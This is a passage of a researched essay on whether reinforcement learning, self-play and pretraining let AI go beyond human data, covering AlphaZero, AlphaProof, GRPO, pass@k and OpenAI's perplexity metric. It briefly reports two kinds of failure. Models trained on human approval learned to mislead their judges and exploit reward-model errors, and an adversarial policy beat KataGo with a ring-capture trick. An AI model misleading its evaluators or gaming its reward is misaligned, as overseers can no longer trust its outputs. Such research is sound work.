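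Each of AlphaZero's networks learned a single game. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Only the learning algorithm carries over, and it has to start again with new games.

### Supervised learning from a superhuman teacher

Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks that neither search nor practise, in a paper first titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, the website that Zhang and colleagues used for their experiment on transcendence. Stockfish 16 spent a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion ratings. The networks learned to predict these ratings rather than copy the players' moves. The largest, with 270 million parameters, chooses a move by rating every legal one and picking the one rated highest.

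This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. The version of Stockfish that had supplied its training answers scored 2713 against programs. People and programs rarely play each other, so ratings from one group don't transfer well to the other. Programs may also exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. When all of the network's top moves seemed certain to win, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them, because the network sometimes played on without finishing the game. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that networks of this kind should be called "master" level because the evidence doesn't support "grandmaster".

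Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a human ceiling on supervised learning. Zhang and colleagues' networks, which learned to predict players' moves, never got much above a rating of 1500. Ruoss and colleagues' networks were larger and took the board position as input, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the most important difference was that they learned from Stockfish's answers. As with AlphaFold, the limit appears to lie in the data. Better data does not remove the limit altogether. Ruoss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labels its positions.

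Self-play can also provide the better answers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that played no games during training. It learned from a fixed collection of 500 million games that an earlier reinforcement learning run had generated. *Beyond Search-Imitation* starts from a network trained this way because it is the strongest network that plays without search. A learner can therefore benefit from another system's trial and error without doing any itself, as long as the results were recorded.

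### When self-play needs people

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, started from human games. Players collect resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and a plan may pay off only after thousands of actions. A program that acts at random will almost never carry out such a plan, so it gets no sign that the plan is good. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, which put it above 84% of officially ranked players. It then played against a league of earlier versions of itself and opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses, with a penalty for straying too far from human play.

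In 2019 the final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, though it had not shown that it could beat the best professionals. Silver and Sutton list StarCraft II among the games in which reinforcement learning equalled or exceeded people through self-play, but do not mention that AlphaStar began by learning from human games. Those games gave it some guidance, absent from the rules, about which actions were worth trying.

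Self-play has another weakness in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and each needs allies to win. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent called DORA to play a version without messages, using no human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, the researchers found evidence that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents whose training had begun with human play.

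In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a best strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does, and a program can in principle find it by playing against itself. No such guarantee exists when players need to cooperate. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work if everyone does the same, so a program that had practised only with copies of itself might learn to drive on the left and then do badly among drivers who keep to the right.

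Researchers at Meta later combined self-play with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. They tested the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Two versions of it averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games. Diplodocus learned from human games which conventions people follow, which it could not have discovered by playing only against itself.

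### Simple strategies that beat Go programs

Even in a two-player game, self-play can leave serious weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trains in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to defeat KataGo. The opponent started from random settings and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could use to predict replies. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing far above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million search steps per move.

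The opponent was bad at Go and lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo failed to recognise in time. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. A system can therefore play far better than every professional in normal games and still lose regularly to a person who knows its weakness.

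In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real programs learn from a limited sample of games, and copies of KataGo evidently did not punish one another for this mistake. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. Practice on positions from the attack stopped the original opponent completely, but after that opponent trained further, its win rate rose back to 92%. After nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, a new opponent still won 81% of games, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. The third defence, a different kind of network, was also vulnerable.

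Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because playing an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may discourage exploration. Amateurs easily learn to handle the rings, so the programs lack something that human players can pick up. More human games would not necessarily have taught them this, because strong players have little reason to create such positions against each other. The opponent that found the weakness also had no human games, and gained its advantage by practising against KataGo instead of a copy of itself.

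### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

The correctness of a formal proof is as clear as the result of a game, but formal mathematics has no opponent and no standard starting position, so a program that learns by proving theorems needs a large supply of theorems to try. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the published account of AlphaProof, gives numbers of proof steps and problems instead of proofs. It therefore does not confirm Silver and Sutton's figures of a hundred thousand human proofs and a hundred million generated by the system.

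People contributed more than formal proofs to AlphaProof's training. Its network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. A language model also translated roughly a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove.

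AlphaProof's training loop resembled AlphaGo Zero's. The network proposed steps, a tree search explored sequences of them, and the proof checker Lean determined which steps were valid. The network then learned from the successful proofs and disproofs, though a tenth of its training examples came from human proofs. A scheduler favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts and failed on others, which kept the difficulty close to its ability, much as an equal opponent does in self-play. Mistranslated problems were still useful, because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving the formal statement it was given.

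Learning from the human proof steps took about ten chip-days of computation, and the main phase of trial and error took 80,000. During that phase, the share of unfamiliar competition problems that AlphaProof could solve rose steadily from the level reached through imitation. The network also got better at guiding the search, which then needed fewer attempts to reach the same success rate.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Unlike the contestants, AlphaProof received problems that experts had translated into Lean, and it spent two to three days on each of its three solutions, practising on variants of the problem. AI systems have since proved far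 harder theorems. AlphaProof worked with a fixed library of mathematical concepts, and Hubert and colleagues regard adding new concepts to it as a challenge beyond solving problems.

### What these domains have in common

Go, chess, shogi and formal proof share three properties that suit this way of learning:

- **Exact rules:** A computer can work out precisely what follows from a move or a proof step, so the program can look ahead before it commits itself.
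- **Cheap trials:** AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A professional who played one game a day would need more than 13,000 years.
- **A certain verdict:** The rules decide who won, and a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A move that every expert dislikes still earns full reward if it wins.

These properties are not always sufficient, since StarCraft II and Diplomacy have them too. The learner also has to find good behaviour by chance often enough to reinforce it, and its practice partners have to resemble the players it will eventually meet. Programming is similar to the board games in some respects, since a computer can run a program thousands of times with little compute. But the results are less certain, because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

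## Does reinforcement learning give a language model new abilities?

AlphaGo Zero began with random settings, so all its skill at Go came from its own games. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on text that includes thousands of worked solutions to problems like the ones it will practise on. If its test score then rises, trial and error may have created a new ability, or it may have made the model use an existing ability more often. If practice only increases the use of existing abilities, even a type C system is limited to what a model can learn from human text during pretraining.

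In *DeepSeek-R1*, the best-known example, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a Chinese AI company's base model, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. They gave it no human solutions to copy. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, the model's share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it checked and corrected its own steps more often. Self-correction may not have been a new ability, because the base model had learned to predict text from textbooks and web forums, which contain many examples of people correcting themselves.

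### How a verifier trains a model

The model writes several complete attempts at the same problem, say eight. A verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs each program against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

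If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the network to make every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It doesn't identify which steps led to the correct answer, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the key idea. Over many attempts, detours should appear at about the same rate in failures as in successes, so their credit cancels out.

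If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will succeed at least once in about 8% of groups of eight. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 will contain a success. The base model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can make it reliable.

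Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a constant β multiplied by the KL divergence, the measure D of the gap between two distributions from the theory of log-perplexity. For a single problem, the best possible result under this penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing attempt y, r(y) is the attempt's reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is right 1% of the time and β is 0.1. Each correct attempt becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the failures, and the trained model is right 99.6% of the time. But if one correct method was ten times as common as another before training, it still is afterwards, and an attempt with a probability of zero stays at zero.

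The formula defines what it would mean to draw out an ability without creating one, but it treats each problem separately. A real network uses the same settings for every problem, so practice on easy problems can change how it handles hard ones it has never solved.

### Rewards from human judges

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no verifier. Developers instead collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual version the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

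1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. A lead of 1 raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly with the reward model, which can score millions of answers without anyone reading them.

Silver and Sutton argue that such training usually has a ceiling, because people cannot reward what they fail to appreciate. But that ceiling can be higher than what the judges could do themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 human choices between short video clips. People can recognise a good backflip without knowing how to control the robot's joints. The judges also saw what the robot did before they judged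 it, so they were more like Silver and Sutton's cake eater than the chef who marks a recipe on paper.

In the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but the move turned out to be strong and AlphaGo won. If AlphaGo's training had rewarded moves that experts approved of in advance, it would have learned to avoid that move.

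Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a ceiling of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of the human judge, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then trained language models to please the smaller ones. By the judge's standard, the answers first improved and then got worse. The scores closely followed the curve

R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

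where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Beyond that point, the language model gains mainly by exploiting the reward model's errors. Larger reward models with more data had higher peaks, so the cap came from how accurately the reward model predicted the judge, and had nothing to do with how well the judge could have answered.

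The errors can also come from a human judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. Training for human approval made people more likely to accept the models' answers, but it did not make the answers correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

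Human judgement limits a model's performance once people can no longer tell a better answer from a worse one. Over many comparisons, people's random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the biases they share do not.

### What the base model could already do

To find out whether a base model already had an ability, researchers give it many chances to show it. Under the measure pass@k, a problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

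pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Someone who saw only one answer would probably conclude that the model couldn't solve it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare open models before and after training against verifiers. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to the AIME. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers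 found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with diagrams, though they started those tests from models already trained to follow instructions.

Training can make a model better than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but worse when each gets many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while the trained model has a 90% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5 on average and the trained model 72. With 256 attempts, the base model solves practically all 100, while the trained model still solves only 80. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern during one training run. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

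On the AIME, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model did not also solve in at least one attempt. In a check of only two problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions probabilities about as high as those of its own most likely solutions. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its answers more varied did not restore its lost coverage.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a theoretical analysis from October 2026, offers an explanation for the loss. It considers a model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Without a KL penalty, training makes the model converge on the valid strategies it was most likely to pick at the start. An unusual method can therefore disappear even though it gives correct answers. That would be a serious drawback in research, where the usual methods have often already failed.

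In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were accurate. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. Random rewards did not work on Llama models, which suggests that studies based only on Qwen models may overstate how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from existing abilities.

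Imitating solutions written by a much stronger model did extend what one model could solve. In Yue and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained this way, outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each had. Imitation added abilities where trial and error did not, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Silver and Sutton's argument. But those abilities came from the stronger model, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning.

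### Lucky guesses and the limits of pass@k

The measure becomes meaningless when k is large enough. A program that chose tokens at random would eventually write any proof, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts to produce a particular 100-token proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, few enough for developers to run in practice.

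Lucky guesses are a more practical concern. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the models had solved. In five of the base model's six clear cases, at least one solution was soundly reasoned. Six problems is a small sample, but the programming results support the same conclusion, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

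Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from a larger check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning sound. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even when both were allowed many attempts per problem. The result depends on how well the judging model detects bad reasoning, but it suggests that some of the correct answers base models reach only after many attempts come from faulty reasoning.

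High pass@k is useful when there is a way to pick out the correct answer. If a model writes 256 proofs and only one is valid, a proof checker can find it, and the other 255 only waste computing time. But a patient who gets 256 diagnoses, one of them correct, is no better off without a way to tell which one it is. For problems with no verifier, raising the chance that a single answer is correct from 1% to 90% is most of what people mean by learning to do something.

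### Longer practice and new combinations

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tested this in *ProRL* by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, though, the share of problems the trained model solved at least once in many attempts stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

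*ProRL* is strong evidence that the narrowing is not inevitable, but it is not a clean test of what a base model can learn. The starting model had already been trained on a much larger model's solutions. It may also have failed some of the puzzles because their formats were unfamiliar, in which case part of the gain would come from learning the formats.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run in which continuing unchanged made scores on competitive programming problems fall sharply. In other runs, progress stopped while the KL divergence rose rapidly. The remedy was to restart from the current model and measure the KL penalty from there. In the single-problem formula, each restart makes the trained model the new π₀, so the preference for correct attempts multiplies again. But a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied, so restarts alone cannot explain success on problems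 that the model could never solve, and something has to carry over from other problems.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated one way that reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they invented functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that Llama-3.1-8B could not have seen them in pretraining. One function might reverse a string and another double every letter. The model first learned each function by itself. It then practised by trial and error on problems that applied one function to the output of another, without seeing the definitions again. Afterwards it could handle pairs it had never practised and, less reliably, chains of more than two functions.

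The model also transferred its skill at combining functions to a different kind of task, if it already knew that task's basic operations. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems worked much less well. Abreu and colleagues' model, which also learned by prediction, mostly failed to connect facts that it knew separately. Yuan and colleagues also found that trial and error helped most on problems where the starting model did badly even with many attempts. They suggest that earlier studies saw little new ability because those studies tested problems that base models could already solve given many attempts.

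Much of mathematics consists of putting known steps together in new ways, so if learning to combine two functions the model already had doesn't count as a new ability, few human discoveries would count either. A stronger objection is the difference in scale, since chaining invented string functions is far simpler than finding a useful combination among thousands of theorems.

The order in which a model practises can determine whether it gets a strong training signal or none. Suppose a problem has three steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in 0.1% of attempts, so eight attempts will almost always all fail. If it first practises the steps separately until it gets each right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem 73% of the time. On this basis, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues,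 against Yue and colleagues, that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. AlphaProof's scheduler relied on the same principle, favouring problems that AlphaProof sometimes solved.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that GRPO tends to reinforce correct proofs that were already likely and neglect rare ones. Giving extra reward for correct proofs that the model was unlikely to generate increased the share of theorems it could prove when given many attempts. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from this particular algorithm, and developers can correct it.

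### Pachocki's case for compression

The experiments so far used small models that anyone can download. Jakub Pachocki argues, based on OpenAI's largest models, that most of the intelligence comes from pretraining. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes AI development as building a large computer, using it to train a compressor on a huge body of data, and then drawing out the compressor's latent abilities. Reinforcement learning is part of that last step, along with prompting and other kinds of further training.

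A model that predicts text can also compress it by giving likely tokens short codes. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains that the smallest average size to which a text can be losslessly compressed equals its average surprise under the true distribution. A model's log-perplexity is the average length of its code per token. Compression can therefore require intelligence for the same reason prediction can. For example, a model that cannot factor a large product needs extra bits to store the factors that follow it in a text.

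Pachocki reports which abilities appeared as log-perplexity fell on OpenAI's main test data. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI then built its reasoning models by training that ability further. What he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another after it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. That model would compress the same code to a file about 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 would.

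He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. No one knew in advance which abilities would appear at the earlier values either. The figures show which abilities accompanied lower log-perplexity, but they don't provide a formula for predicting new ones.

The test data is OpenAI's own code, a fixed snapshot kept out of training according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code has the advantage that models are unlikely to have memorised it from the web. But a model can get better at predicting it simply because its training included more code, and Pachocki says that scores on code would be a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason. He lists four limits of the measure:

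- **Comparison:** Companies use different test data and different mixtures of training data.
- **Relevance:** Nobody needs log-perplexity itself, and a value does not correspond to a particular task.
- **Later training:** Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its log-perplexity.
- **Unknown floor:** Nobody knows how much of the code is unpredictable. As models approach the floor, the figure will fall more slowly, and small improvements may correspond to larger gains in ability.

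Independent studies support a link between compression and ability, though its shape is uncertain. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared about 30 public models and found that their average test scores rose almost in a straight line as they compressed text better. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that a logarithmic curve fitted coding ability better. Both studies compare different models, so neither shows that better compression by itself causes higher scores.

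### When ability rose and the loss did not

OpenAI's curve also provides the main evidence against using it alone. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on the blog thezvi that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. In that time, models went from struggling with competition mathematics to solving most of it. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has improved quickly again. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the whole curve as evidence that pretraining has not levelled off, which can be true even if there was a long pause in the middle.

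Some of the pause may be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cut the same file into 10% fewer tokens, each token would contain more information, and a model that compressed the file 10% better would still score 0.91. Mowshowitz mentions this possibility, and also that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI has admitted its test set is small.

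Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4, 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it cannot register what that stage adds. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

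| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet differ less, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

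The index has an arbitrary scale, so 22 points mean little alone. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, found at its launch that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete. If that held for these models, o3 could handle tasks about twenty times as long as GPT-4o could. Epoch AI data on frontier models shows that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

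Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text with a Z in it. Developers could use subtler versions of this trick to evade a limit on perplexity. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan has the same concern and adds that such a limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind researchers told PYMNTS that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate.

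### Whether the two accounts conflict

Kaplan's figures show that loss alone does not measure ability, a limit Pachocki had already listed. But the figures do not show that reinforcement learning created the abilities, because a model's index score reflects how often it succeeds. Yue and colleagues' trained models also succeeded far more often, yet they solved no wider a range of problems. To find out whether reinforcement learning created o3's abilities or made existing ones more reliable, someone would have to give GPT-4o's base model hundreds or thousands of attempts at the problems o3 solves.

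Pachocki's mathematics results are ambiguous in the opposite direction. The model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 had better pretraining than its predecessors, but its lower log-perplexity may not have caused the jump in results. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but asks how much of the correlation arises because everything about the models keeps improving together. A cleaner experiment would give two base models, with log-perplexities of 0.80 and 0.76, the same further training and then test them on the same open problems.

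Pretraining and reinforcement learning may both matter because training with a verifier depends on the model sometimes succeeding. If a base model solves a kind of problem once in a million attempts, reinforcement learning with groups of eight attempts gets almost no signal from it. Better pretraining might raise the success rate to one in a hundred, which would barely change average log-perplexity if such problems are rare in the test data. Reinforcement learning could then make the model reliable at these problems, and the model could use that skill as a step in solving harder problems that the base model had never solved. In that case, the final ability would depend on both stages together and couldn't be divided into a share from each.

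Reinforcement learning may also be able to improve existing base models much further. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training alone could turn them into an AI researcher better than any human. If that happened without a change in the loss, calling the researcher's skill latent would be informative only if the base model could do the same research in a feasible number of attempts.

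## What can be learned only by acting on the world?

A proof checker can reward a correct proof using computation alone, but someone has to give a new drug to patients to find out what it does. There are three reasons to think a learner must sometimes act for itself. Records of what happened may not show what caused it, an imitator may never see how to recover from its own mistakes, and some facts aren't recorded anywhere.

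### Cause and effect

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severe cases and half mild. The doctors decided who got a certain drug based only on severity.

| | Severe cases that recovered | Mild cases that recovered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 200 of 400 (50%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 295 of 500 (59%) |
| Without the drug | 40 of 100 (40%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

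The drug helps both groups. But patients who took it recovered less often overall, because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases, who were less likely to recover anyway. Statisticians call severity a confounder because it affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. If nobody recorded severity, we would have only the last column, and the drug would look harmful.

A model trained on that column would predict the hospital's records as well as anything could. Given that a patient took the drug, 59% is the right probability of recovery. The figure misleads only someone who wants to know what would happen if she prescribed it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first quantity as P(recovery | drug) and the second as P(recovery | do(drug)), where "do" means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing which treatment a patient got:

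P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%

The weights differ because 80% of the patients who took the drug were severe cases, compared with half of all patients. By the same calculation, 65% would recover if nobody took it. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points, although it appears to lower the rate by 21 points in the raw data.

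More records of this kind would not help, because even a billion of them would only give the same 59% and 80% more precisely. The records would also look the same if severity made no difference and the drug were a mild poison, so no calculation on them can determine which case is true. The records lack the necessary information, unlike the problem of factoring a large number, where the only obstacle is computing power.

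Random assignment supplies it, because if the doctors toss a coin for each patient, the two groups will contain about the same mix of severe and mild cases, and of everything else that might affect recovery, including factors nobody has thought of. The recovery rates then come out near 72.5% and 65%.

Sometimes a chance event can stand in for an experiment, so a system can learn the effect of an action from existing data. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, uses the example of an airline whose fares and ticket sales both rise during holidays. A system that learned from its sales data might conclude that higher fares attract customers. But fares also rise when fuel costs do, even if no more people want to travel. If a rise in fuel costs adds $20 to the fare and the airline then sells 10 fewer seats per flight, each extra dollar reduces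 sales by about half a seat. The method fails if fuel costs are linked to sales in some other way, for example because a recession lowers the price of oil and also keeps people at home. The sales data alone usually can't rule that out.

More importantly, people have been running experiments for centuries and writing down the results. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested six remedies on twelve sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. A model can learn from Lind's report what citrus does for scurvy without treating anybody. Likewise, one sentence in a journal about a randomised trial of the hospital's drug would be better evidence of the drug's effect than a billion of the hospital's records. So the causal argument applies only to causes that nobody has tested and that no lucky accident like the fuel price reveals.

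### Learning to experiment by reading

Human writing also describes how to run experiments. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a learner can pick up that skill without practising it. They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who first changed some variables to see what each one affected, then used the findings to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training. In new environments, they experimented in the same way and discovered causal links that never appeared in the recordings. A language model was also able to do something similar when given a few written examples of experiments with explanations.

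The agents had to be able to intervene after training, because they had no other way to find the new links. But the result shows that a system may need to act to discover a particular fact without needing to act to become good at discovering facts, two needs that the ceiling claim tends to merge. For example, a chemist who has learned experimental method from books still needs a laboratory to make discoveries.

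Imitation can also teach a system to mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. Shao points out that experts often act on information that nobody recorded. Suppose a doctor sees a laboratory result and prescribes antibiotics only for bacterial infections, but the records leave the result out. If half of the infections are bacterial, a model that imitates the records writes "antibiotics" half of the time. It then assigns a probability of 100% to a bacterial infection, because doctors wrote the word only when the infection was bacterial. But the model wrote it without seeing the laboratory result, so the probability is still 50%.

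Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed such errors in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021) and called them "auto-suggestive delusions". Unlike the doctor's choice, the model's is not evidence about the infection, so the model should treat its own action as an intervention, which leaves the probability at 50%. The paper shows that a system can learn to do this if its training includes corrections to actions it chose itself, which predicting a fixed text does not provide. A base model that invents the title of a scientific paper may therefore continue as if it had read the paper.

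Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, also at DeepMind, proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent which keeps performing well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The closer the agent comes to perfect performance, the more accurate the model has to be. The proof shows how to recover the model by varying the conditions and noting where the agent switches from one decision to another. It covers simplified tasks in which the agent's decision affects its reward but not the rest of the environment.

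A system that keeps prescribing well when the hospital starts admitting only mild cases must in some form represent the separate effects of severity and the drug. If its training data cannot reveal those effects, no method of training on that data will make it reliable under every such change, however large the network is. But the theorem only requires that the agent have this knowledge and doesn't specify the source, so a report of someone else's trial is enough.

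### An imitator's own mistakes

A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of careful driving show almost nothing else. A system that imitates them will sooner or later steer slightly wrong and drift towards the verge, where it has few examples to follow, so it steers worse and drifts further.

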